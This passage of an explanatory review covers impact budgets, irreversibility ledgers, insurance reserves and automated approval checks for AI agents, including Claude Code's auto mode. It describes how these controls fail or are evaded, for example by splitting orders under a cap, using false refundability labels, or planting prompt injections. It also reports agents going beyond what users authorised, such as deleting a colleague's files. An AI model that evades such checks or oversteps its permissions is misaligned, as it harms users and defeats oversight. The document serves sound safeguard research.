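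This result is helpful, but it depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the measure gives every catastrophe at least ten times the impact of any acceptable plan. Turner admits that people would have to judge this informally. A catastrophe that the measure missed, such as one caused through another system, would have a low impact score and could become the agent's best choice early on. The starting value also has to be safe, because a threefold margin does not help a designer who starts above it. Turner would start at the impact of one paperclip.

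Knowing when to stop raising the budget may be harder in practice than in the mathematics. A colleague warned Turner that people would get greedy under his scheme: once they had a useful agent, they would want to see what it could do with a slightly larger allowance. Turner accepted this but thought the scheme was still better than a method with no adjustable limit, where nobody would know beforehand how much impact the agent was allowed.

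### Whether a strict budget leaves a useful agent

A critic of Turner's later version doubted that there is a useful middle range of penalties. An agent asked to put a strawberry on a plate might do nothing at a high penalty and take over the world at a low one, with no setting at which it just moves the strawberry. Turner's threefold margin rules this out only if its assumptions hold. The SafeLife agents also stopped moving when the penalty was large enough, though they did useful work at lower settings.

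Even a budget that works perfectly rules out large projects. A commenter on *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* concedes that low-impact AI can't do "really ambitious stuff", at least for now, but values the research mainly for what it reveals about power. A contributor to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* suggests that even a full solution to impact measurement might not be useful. Another worry raised there is that the topic distracts researchers from more promising work.

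The objection is weaker when reaching the limit triggers review, since a person can still approve a bridge whose impact exceeds any modest budget. The agent is then useless only if nearly everything it does needs approval.

The budget could also grow with experience. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes an AI system that would begin by helping in low-impact ways while it learns what people want. Its impact penalty would fade as it gathered evidence that it had understood them. Employers similarly raise a new manager's spending limit after a good first year. But a clean record on small actions is weak evidence of how an agent will handle large ones, particularly if it has never had the chance to do serious damage.

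### Adjusting the penalty after each loss

Overman and Bayati, who replaced AUP's attainable utilities with overseers' scores, also avoid choosing a fixed penalty weight. Their penalty Δ is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a safe default, such as handing the decision to a person. The software chooses the action with the highest value of

U − λΔ

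where *U* is the agent's own rating of the action. It then observes a loss ℓ, from 0 for no harm to 1, and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If α is 0.10 and η is 0.1, an action that causes a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, while a harmless action lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which is how the method arrives at a 10% rate.

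The weight λ is in effect a running total, equal to its starting value plus η times all losses so far in excess of the allowance. When the total rises, the agent chooses the default more often. If a refund agent's default were passing the claim to a clerk, a run of bad refunds would automatically send more claims to review.

Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* actions

average loss ≤ α + ((Λ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

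where λ₀ is the starting weight and Λ is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the default. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has picked. It assumes that the default never causes a loss, that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the default, and that the software sees each loss immediately. A fixed maximum delay adds a term that shrinks as *n* grows. Poor overseers don't break the guarantee, but they make Λ larger, so the limit takes longer to work and the agent may fall back on the default more often.

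The guarantee is weak at first. If Λ is 2, λ₀ is 0 and the other settings are as above, the average loss could reach 31% after 100 actions, 12.1% after 1,000 and 10.2% after 10,000. In the worst case, each of the first 23 actions would cause a loss before λ rose high enough to stop the agent.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each assigned one issue, such as harm or honesty. The default was the option with the fewest violations, and only avoidable violations counted as losses. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

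| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a 10% target, the violation rate was about half the unconstrained rate, and the agent kept about 90% of the reward. Rewards varied considerably between runs, so the small differences mean little. With a 5% target, the violation rate exceeded the target, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs. A more serious limitation is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 both played the game and, in separate calls, identified the violations. If the model failed to recognise some kind of harm, λ would not respond to it.

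This method and Turner's budget give quite different answers to the seven questions.

| Question | Turner's 2018 budget | Overman and Bayati |
|---|---|---|
| Which effects count? | Changes in the agent's ability to achieve many goals | Losses that someone observes |
| Against what baseline? | The agent doing nothing from this step on | A default action that causes no loss |
| In what unit? | The impact of making one paperclip | Average loss per action |
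| Added up across which actors? | One agent | One agent |
| Over what period? | A long fixed period, such as 100 years | The whole run |
| Measured by whom? | The agent, using its own model | Whoever reports the losses |
| With what consequence? | The agent stops | The agent chooses the default more often |

Turner's budget is meant to prevent damage before any has been observed, while Overman and Bayati's method adjusts only in response to observed losses. They say that it controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they recommend separate monitoring of individual actions. This is because the update rule lowers λ a little after every harmless action, so the agent is least cautious after a long safe period. Unless the designer sets a minimum of zero, λ can become negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus for departing from the default. A shop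 could reasonably use the method for refunds that are $20 too generous, since it will see many of them and can afford each one, but if the agent deleted the customer database, λ would rise only after the deletion.

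## Irreversibility budgets for agents that use tools

Two proposals from 2026 use the name "irreversibility budget". Both count each action against a budget according to how reversible it is, whether or not it has caused a loss. The first adds up scores between 0 and 1, and the second adds up amounts of money.

### A score for every tool call

In *The Controllability Trap*, the AI safety researcher Subramanyam Sahoo proposes a budget for military agents. Each tool call *a* has an irreversibility score, ι(a). Reading a database scores 0 because it changes nothing, while transmitting permission to release a weapon scores 1 because nobody can take it back. After *t* calls, the agent has used

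I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

A commander sets a limit on total irreversibility for each mission. When the total reaches the limit, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. The agent must also present its planned tool calls in advance, with the irreversibility they would add to the total, so that the commander can intervene sooner.

A group of agents also has its own budget, which limits the combined total its members can use. Sahoo illustrates this with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. Each drone has a budget of 5.0 and the group has 25.0. If all eight used their full budgets, the total would be 40, so the group limit would stop them at an average of about 3.1 each.

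The scenario is an illustration, not an experiment, and neither budget runs out in it. An adversary feeds the drones false sensor data, and one drone then only partly obeys an order to ignore the supposed target. At that point, 71% of the irreversibility budget remains. The drones lose some of their freedom to act because of a different measure, the gap between their beliefs and the commander's.

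Taken literally, the rest of the design would limit the drones to reversible actions before their budgets ran out. Sahoo tracks six measures of human control, including the share of the budget remaining, and uses the lowest as the overall score. When that score falls below 0.6, agents may take only reversible actions. If the software calculates the score for each drone, a drone can take no more irreversible actions once it has used more than 2.0 of its 5.0 budget. No single call scores more than 1, so a drone's total can't exceed 3.0. Eight drones would use at most 24.0, just under the group's limit.

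### Where the scores come from

Sahoo would have developers score the tools, the agencies that buy the system check the scores, and national regulators set minimum standards for the method. A score should reflect whether anyone can reverse the change a tool makes, how much the change affects, and how urgently someone would have to reverse it. These criteria leave open how to combine the three into one number, and Sahoo lists calibration as a limitation of all six measures.

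The scale handles very large actions badly because it stops at 1. Under the budget rule alone, a drone with a limit of 5.0 could transmit five weapons authorisations before it had to pause. A commander would presumably want to approve the first one, so the budget needs a threshold for single actions as well.

Like risk ratings from 1 to 10, the scores also can't be added reliably, because two calls that score 0.5 each don't necessarily matter as much as one that scores 1.

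### Charging for the loss that remains

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, instead measure irreversible loss in money. They treat it as a limited resource that must be reserved before use, like memory in an operating system. The charge for an action is its residual loss, which is what remains after refunds, repairs and cancellations. A cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract may have the same face value but very different charges.

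Nobody knows the residual loss in advance, so the software charges a cautious estimate. In the main example, a company loses an average of 25% of an order's value after recovering what it can. The software charges 52%, the 95th percentile, which the actual loss should exceed only one time in twenty. It therefore charges $7,800 for a $15,000 order.

The ledger handles each proposed action in four steps:

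1. **Charge.** Software outside the agent's control identifies the type of action and looks up its charge. If it doesn't recognise the action, it applies the highest charge that could fit.
2. **Reserve.** The software checks that the charge fits within the remaining budgets of the agent, its workflow (the agents working on the same job) and the company. It sets the amount aside in all three at once.
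3. **Confirm or cancel.** If the action goes ahead, the charge stays on the ledger for the rest of the period. If the agent cancels the action or successfully undoes it, the software returns the charge.
4. **Deny.** If the charge doesn't fit in any one of the three budgets, the software refuses the action or sends it to a person.

If each $15,000 order uses $7,800 of a $250,000 budget, thirty-two orders use $249,600, and the software refuses the thirty-third. If a person approves that order anyway, the software records it under a separate allowance and leaves the budget unchanged. This lets the company later distinguish the risks that someone accepted from those that went unnoticed.

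Returning a charge is a form of netting, and as with emission decreases, someone has to check that the recovery happened. The order of steps also matters. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes similar reservations for computing resources, points out that an accounting failure after an external action can't undo the action. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement is available, its software charges the full amount reserved.

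| Question | Scores from 0 to 1 | Residual-loss ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Which effects count? | Consequences that nobody can undo | Losses that remain after recovery |
| Against what baseline? | A fully reversible action, which scores 0 | The agent not taking the action |
| In what unit? | Points, at most 1 per tool call | US dollars in the main example |
| Added up across which actors? | One agent, and also its group | One agent, its workflow and the company |
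| Over what period? | One mission | A fixed period, such as a trading day |
| Measured by whom? | The agent's tool software, using developers' scores | Software outside the agent |
| With what consequence? | The agent pauses until a commander reauthorises it | The software refuses the action or asks a person |

### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the ledger on a simulated company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often, and the company would tolerate $250,000 of residual loss in a trading day. Ordinary orders used about 85% of the budget. Then a supplier's price rise gave every agent a reason to buy at once, and for a short time each was a hundred times more likely to place an order.

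With only the individual caps, the software approved every order, and losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging about $600,000, or 2.4 times the limit. With the ledger, losses never exceeded the limit. They averaged only 48% of it because the software charged 52% for orders that lost 25% on average.

With a thousand agents, losses under the individual caps reached 48 times the limit. That multiple is not very surprising, because the researchers kept the limit at $250,000 while twenty times as many agents caused twenty times the loss. A real company would probably have tightened the caps long before it had a thousand agents, but it would have had to do so each time it added agents. The same caps were safe with ten agents but not with fifty, whereas the ledger worked at every size without adjustment.

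The researchers also simulated an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into orders below the cap. The individual caps let all of it through, and total losses rose to 3.9 times the limit. The ledger, which doesn't detect theft but limits how much can be stolen, let through $459,000, however finely the attacker divided the transfer. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced this to $200,000.

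A simpler control stops all the agents once observed losses reach the limit. With instant information, this worked almost as well, and losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. When information was delayed by the length of the buying rush, losses reached 2.2 times the limit, nearly as bad as with no shared control.

### The cost in blocked work

The ledger let through all the routine orders before the rush but only 14% of the orders during it. Many of the blocked orders were presumably sensible, since a good purchasing agent should buy before a price rise. Once the rush had used up the budget, routine orders also had to wait for the next period.

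A larger budget blocks fewer actions but gives less protection. With a budget of $500,000, up to 33% of runs exceeded the $250,000 that the company could tolerate. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra actions per period worked better. It restored 93% of the work after the rush and added $75,000 of recorded, approved risk. This would help a real company only if that person examined the fifty orders properly.

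One faulty workflow can also use up the budget that others need. In the simulation, a second workflow with no fault could complete only 48% of its work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the company's budget raised this to 89%. An attacker could deliberately block work this way. Sahoo describes a similar attack on military agents, in which an enemy disrupts the measures of human control until the agents have to restrict themselves.

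Charging by residual loss blocks less work. When some orders were refundable and others final, the ledger let through 1.8 times as much business as an equally safe cap on face value. The advantage fell to 1.2 times as the types of order became more alike, so a company whose orders all carry similar risks could reasonably choose the simpler cap.

### When the charges are wrong

The ledger guarantees only that the recorded charges stay within the budget. Actual losses also depend on whether those charges are correct, and the researchers caused incorrect charges in three ways.

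| Problem | Runs in which losses exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Charges at half their proper value | 32% |
| Final transfers labelled as refundable | 77% |
| A shared event that cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |

Half the proper charge is 26% of an order's value, barely more than the average loss of 25%. At that charge, a full ledger leaves almost no margin, so ordinary bad luck can push losses over the limit. At four times the proper charge, only 5% of the proposed business went through, but managers would soon notice that their agents had stopped buying. Undercharging looks like normal operation until the losses arrive, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend charging too much when in doubt.

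False labels let colluding agents move $1.0 million. The design makes this harder because the software assigns the labels itself, based on the tool, the request details and, later, the receipt. People still have to write and check the labeling rules, and a mistake in one rule could count the wrong amount against the budget for every action it covers.

Correlated losses are the hardest problem. The event that makes every agent buy may also make every order harder to cancel. If recovery falls to 25%, thirty-two orders of $15,000 lose about $360,000 on average, although the ledger still shows less than $250,000. Raising the charges during the event helped only if the software detected it almost immediately. When detection took a tenth as long as the rush itself, losses exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and when it took twice that long, the higher charges made no difference.

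Mohammadi and Bindschaedler criticise Sahoo's budget for simply adding up scores, which they think suits a few closely supervised agents but not a large fleet. Their own ledger also adds up charges, so it fails when losses are correlated. They acknowledge that the main unsolved problem is setting charges for actions that depend on one another.

A 95th-percentile charge also ignores losses that have less than a 5% chance of happening. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise costs nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so an agent could take the action a hundred times without using any of its budget, at an expected cost of $400,000. A better charge would be the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, known as expected shortfall, which is $80,000 here. The ledger could use expected shortfall without any other change.

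Resetting the budget each period creates another gap. When an attacker spread a campaign over three budget periods, the resets let 72% of it through. The researchers also tried one limit for all three periods, set at 1.5 times the one-period limit, but it either blocked ordinary work or made no difference. A long-term limit is still worth having, but this result suggests its size is hard to choose.

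### Whether agents really act together

The case for a shared ledger is strongest if many agents tend to take the same risky action at once. To check whether they do, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 records of agents at work in two public tests. In τ-bench, where agents handle customer service requests, the researchers treated separate attempts at the same task as members of one fleet. An agent's choice of external action, such as a payment or a deletion, depended much more on the task than on the individual agent.

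The other test, AgentDojo, plants malicious instructions in material that agents read, an attack called prompt injection. The researchers looked at 35 planted instructions, each encountered by at least 20 agents doing different jobs. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered a given instruction took the same external action, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%.

This is good evidence that agents behave alike when they meet the same trigger. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that such triggers are common, because the tests included shared triggers by design. The records also contain no real losses, so they can't show whether recovery gets harder for everyone at the same time.

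Evidence from working companies is scarce. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that help run computer networks and IT systems, and recommends budgets on what such agents may do. Budgets matter most for agents that make changes, but the review found much less complete evidence for these than for agents that read and diagnose.

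### Setting aside a reserve for each action

Other researchers have borrowed methods from insurance. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes software that compares each of an agent's actions with a safe default. For example, instead of paying a large refund, the agent could draft it for a person to approve. The software sets aside a reserve to cover the extra loss the action might cause. If the agent's remaining budget is too small, the software carries out the default.

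Chen's guarantee is stricter than a 95th-percentile charge. Suppose an agent may take 100 actions, and the shop wants to be 95% sure that its losses never exceed its reserves. The simplest method divides the 5% chance of error equally among the actions, so each reserve must have a 99.95% chance of covering its action's loss. This works even for correlated losses, as long as each estimate accounts for everything that has happened so far. But a loss that should occur only once in 2,000 actions is hard to estimate, particularly for a new agent.

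Chen also tested splitting. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, so an agent with a budget of 500 could not pay it. But coupons of $50 or less needed no reserve, and the agent could issue ten of them. Chen closed this gap by adding up the money paid to each customer over a rolling period and applying the formula

reserve = 1.5 × (total − 50)

to any total above $50. Ten coupons then need the same reserve of 675 as the refund. Without a further rule, the agent could still issue seven coupons before the budget stopped it, so the software calculates the reserve for the whole set before releasing the first. That requires it to know that the ten belong together. Like any total kept separately for each customer, this one also misses accomplices.

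Chen's *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that splitting within one account brings no gain. Like Turner's result for attainable utility, this result doesn't cover someone who can use several accounts.

A budget large enough for a lot of routine work may also be large enough for one disastrous action. In Chen's database tests, no agent carried out a destructive action with a budget of 6,250. When the budget was 4% larger, at 6,500, agents did so in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. A separate threshold for destructive actions would have prevented this.

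In a test with three language models, the models proposed between 1.0 and 2.4 further risky actions on average after the first refusal. The right budget varied greatly between jobs. To release half of the actions agents proposed, Chen needed a budget of 289 for refunds and 6,457 for databases, so a regulator could not sensibly set one budget for all agents.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one risk budget for a whole task. Before each step, the software samples several possible results, scores them and gives most weight to the worst. If the weighted score exceeds the remaining budget, the agent must try something else, and after repeated failures it stops. Across four language models, prompt injections placed in the user's own request succeeded 45% of the time with this method, compared with 77% without a defence, while performance on ordinary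 tasks stayed about the same.

When Pan and colleagues used a plain average instead of emphasizing bad outcomes, attacks on one of the models succeeded 70% of the time rather than 44%. But the scores come from fixed rules and a language model's judgment, so an outsider could not check them as easily as a dollar amount.

### Insurance against an agent's mistakes

Reserves and budgets limit losses in advance, while insurance pays for them afterwards. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard contract that combines the two approaches. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. An underwriter charges $0.20 to insure against failure, and the agent's provider deposits $1 as security. If a covered failure occurs, the underwriter compensates the user up to an agreed limit.

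If the underwriter refuses cover, the job stops unless the user explicitly accepts the full risk, so the refusal works as a review trigger. This has an advantage over letting developers score their own tools, because the underwriter loses money if it is too lenient.

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) use the customer, the task and the record of the agent's actions to estimate losses, because the same command may be harmless in a test system and very costly at a bank. They trigger review only when they expect it to prevent more loss than it costs. On 1,000 records from coding agents, this rule limited the worst losses as well as a panel of AI reviewers did, but sent 19% of jobs to review, compared with 51% for the panel. Accurate insurance prices alone left the worst losses unchanged, because they only determine who pays.

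The dollar figures are uncertain. Xu and colleagues calculated the losses with their own rules, which they based on public incidents because insurers have no large set of claims involving agents. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels the rules produced, but Xu and colleagues say this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

Correlated losses are as much of a problem for insurers as for the shared ledger. Insurers normally rely on having many customers with independent losses, which makes the average loss predictable. Suppose a faulty model update has a 1% chance of costing every customer $10,000, and customers otherwise lose $100 on average. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the standard deviation of the average loss stays near $985 per customer, however many customers the insurer has. Xu and colleagues suggest reinsurance, public support or limits on cover for such events. They also exclude agents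 that set their own goals, whose past behaviour is a poor guide to future losses.

### Harms with no common unit

Most of this work is about money. Hua and colleagues limit their contract to financial assets and say other harms depend heavily on context. Chen counts how much data an agent reads but leaves how to price privacy to later research. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler accept that leaked data, downtime and reputational damage may not convert into dollars. They suggest giving each kind of harm its own charge but did not test this.

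Residual loss is an awkward measure for privacy because a disclosure often can't be undone. Once a stranger has read a customer's address, nobody can make the stranger forget it. The whole harm must then count against the budget, and someone has to decide how bad the disclosure is.

Privacy harms also don't add up like refunds. Sending the same address to the same stranger twice does little extra damage, but sending the address and then the customer's holiday dates may be much worse than sending either alone. Reputational harm is similar, since a company might survive ninety-nine complaints and suffer badly from the hundredth because a newspaper reports it.

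Sahoo's single scale also requires these judgments. Developers make them when they decide whether a leaked address scores 0.3 or 0.8, and a commander who sees only the total can't tell what they decided. Separate budgets make the choices easier to see, because someone must set a limit for each harm. But with separate budgets, an agent could come close to every limit at once, as a factory can with several pollutants.

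Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for separate budgets in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*. They studied the individual fields in an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient of a payment or the text of an email. A web page may reasonably influence the text of an email, but it should never determine who receives a payment. About 12% of the fields set a recipient or other destination, so a rule that limits improper changes to 1% of all fields could allow them in about 8% of destination fields.

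In one of their tests, attackers succeeded in every destination field they targeted under a 10% limit on all fields. The limit still appeared to work well because only 2.9% of all fields had improper changes. A separate 1% limit for destination fields kept improper changes in them to 0.3% or less, but made the agents much less useful. They scored 9–15% on the researchers' measure of usefulness, compared with up to 43% for methods that used a single threshold.

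Separate limits also need enough data for each kind of harm. With *n* past examples, the lowest limit that Rahman and colleagues can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples. Their data had at most 22 examples of passwords and other credentials for any model, so they had to group these with other high-risk fields. A budget for any rare and serious harm would have the same problem, because there would be few past cases for deciding how much an action should count against it.

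## Approval checks in deployed coding agents

Researchers have mostly tested irreversibility budgets in simulations, but programmers already use a simpler impact trigger every day. A coding agent changes files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and a bad command can delete a database or publish a company's private code. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Since August 2026, the default has been an automatic check by a second AI model, which brings in the user mainly after repeated refusals. Anthropic has published data on both designs that help show whether a review works once triggered.

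### Asking before every action

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes Claude Code's original default as "purposefully conservative". Approval prompts depended on the type of action, not the size of its effect, so creating a scratch file required the same approval as deleting a database. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%.

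A 97% approval rate could mean that people were careless or that nearly everything they reviewed was safe. Users' settings are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session this way or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust.

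Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users rejected 39% of these plans but only 3% of the prompts for individual actions. Users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they caught something dangerous. But the difference suggests that they read plans more carefully than prompts. Plans are less frequent, and they are easier to understand than a line of code.

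### What the automatic check blocks

The automatic check, called auto mode, began as an option in March 2026 and became the default on most paid plans on 14 August. Anthropic has since made it the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

It sorts actions into three groups. Reading and searching go ahead, as do specific commands the user has approved in advance. Most edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers keep earlier versions of their files and can undo them. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow the action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. In Anthropic's tests, it performed worse when it was also given those explanations and the results of earlier actions.

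The classifier doesn't calculate an impact score. It applies a long list of written rules, most of which cover three kinds of action:

- **Irreversible actions**, such as destroying files that existed before the session or overwriting a project's shared history (a "force push")
- **Destructive actions**, such as mass deletion in cloud storage or tearing down servers
- **Actions outside the user's environment**, such as sending private data to an unfamiliar website

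By default, the environment consists of the project folder and the online copies of the project that were already linked to it when the session began. A company can add its own servers and websites.

The rule about existing files works like a starting-state baseline. The agent may delete jobs it created earlier in the session, but not files that existed before the session began. This baseline is crude but easy to check, and it protects most of what a user would mind losing.

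Users can override most blocks with a specific instruction. According to Anthropic's documentation, a request to "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, but a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't. Such an approval normally covers one action. The built-in exception is sending code, passwords or other sensitive data to an outside destination, which the check is designed to block even if the user agrees. Companies can add their own rules that users can't override.

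When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, so a person doesn't necessarily review the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it refuses the action and continues working.

These two limits are the closest thing in the design to a budget, but they count refusals rather than impact. An agent can take 200 permitted actions, each with a small effect, without adding to either count.

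### People against the check

To compare the check with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

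The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the check had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. In this experiment, a human reviewer added almost nothing to the check.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Some of this decline may be because people who click quickly see more prompts and so are more likely to reach 50. But it is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue among people using coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, still lists declining attention as a hypothesis for future research.

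The experiment probably understates how well human review can work. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and programmers may pay more attention when a command targets their own database. The 89% figure also doesn't account for false alarms, because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

### Grading the harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two designs in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, the first of which measured the severity of the harm.

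| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| 7 | Serious damage to a live system | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Irreversible harm to a whole company | Leaking all of its source code |

The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It is useful to score this separately from impact. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, has the same impact whether or not the user requested it, but it is a sign that the agent overstepped only if the user did not.

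Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often Claude Code causes serious harm overall. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, that mode would look safer than it was. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence.

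The severity scale combines reversibility with the number of people affected, so it is a reasonable way to set a threshold. But its scores, like other risk ratings, can't be added into a running total.

### The 17% miss rate

Anthropic's engineering account of the check, written before the check became the default, reports a worse result. The company collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Either the employee had refused the action at the time, or someone had flagged it later. The check let through about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

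Some of these misses result from a deliberate choice to reduce false alarms. The classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first has blocked, cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly labelled the action as dangerous but wrongly labelled it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to a force push. These cases are harder to classify than the clearly dangerous commands in the experiment, which may explain why the check did better in the experiment. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and still recommends such review for major changes to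 production.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these studies, and it has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since it reports that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm Anthropic hired to test prompt injections, had no successes in 720 attempts with the check on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so the result is stronger evidence about the models than about the check.

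### An independent test

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checks in three coding agent products. Each agent did 128 software maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files, and the researchers compared its actions with a list of what it was allowed to change.

| Product | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
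|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| OpenAI's Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Alibaba's Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The results are much worse than Anthropic's, mainly because the instructions were deliberately vague. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key allowed only the user's own files, but the agent tried to delete a colleague's, and the check approved the deletion. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that were not in the request or anything else the agent had read.

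When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and submitted the same actions again, the share of unauthorised actions allowed fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checks also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules stated, none of them proposed an unauthorised action. Stronger models didn't reliably help. Much of the problem was therefore that users hadn't stated the rules. But in practice users would have to think of the rules themselves, whereas the researchers took them from the answer key.

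Codex rates how well the user has authorised an action and how much damage it could do. In one run with the rules stated, it blocked all 46 actions that it rated poorly authorised and high-risk. But it allowed 16 of the 30 that it rated poorly authorised and medium-risk, and in its reasons for 15 of those 16, it mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. A trigger based only on impact would also allow such actions, even though the user had ruled them out.

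### Judging effects instead of commands

People and classifiers usually judge a command by its text, which may not reveal its impact. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and then rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same text can remove only files that the computer can regenerate in one project, but the source code and its entire history in another.

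Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there and lists what changed. A model compares the changes with the user's request, and Caper then keeps them or restores the snapshot. With Caper, 6.7% of 682 test tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8–21.2% with six other systems, including Claude Code's check. On a second set of tasks, in which the researchers had hidden the harmful behaviour inside a tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper and at least 35.3% with the other systems. Caper blocked only 1% of the matching harmless tasks.

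Wu and colleagues built the second set themselves, so it may suit their method. Still, unlike the other checks, Caper measures impact as a difference from a recorded baseline. It can do so only for effects that stay inside the workspace. Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email, so Caper cuts off outside network access while it tests a command.

### When more review catches less

As Turan's simulation suggested, a limit that triggers too much review weakens the review. Figures from Anthropic's experiment show how large the effect could be. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions. A very sensitive trigger sends all ten to a person, but it also sends so many harmless ones that the person has already answered more than 50 prompts when the dangerous ones arrive. The catch rate by then is 5%, so the person stops an average of 0.5 dangerous actions. A narrower trigger misses two of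 the ten but sends the other eight early, when the catch rate is 17%, so the person stops about 1.4, almost three times as many.

But even the person with the shorter list lets through more than eight of the ten. Cutting the number of prompts is not enough if people can't tell from a prompt what is at stake.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found much better human review. In theNDA-free simulation, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Those asked to review every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. The unwanted actions were often mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 13.6%. But it shows that people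 can reject a good share of unwanted actions when the prompts are few and clear.

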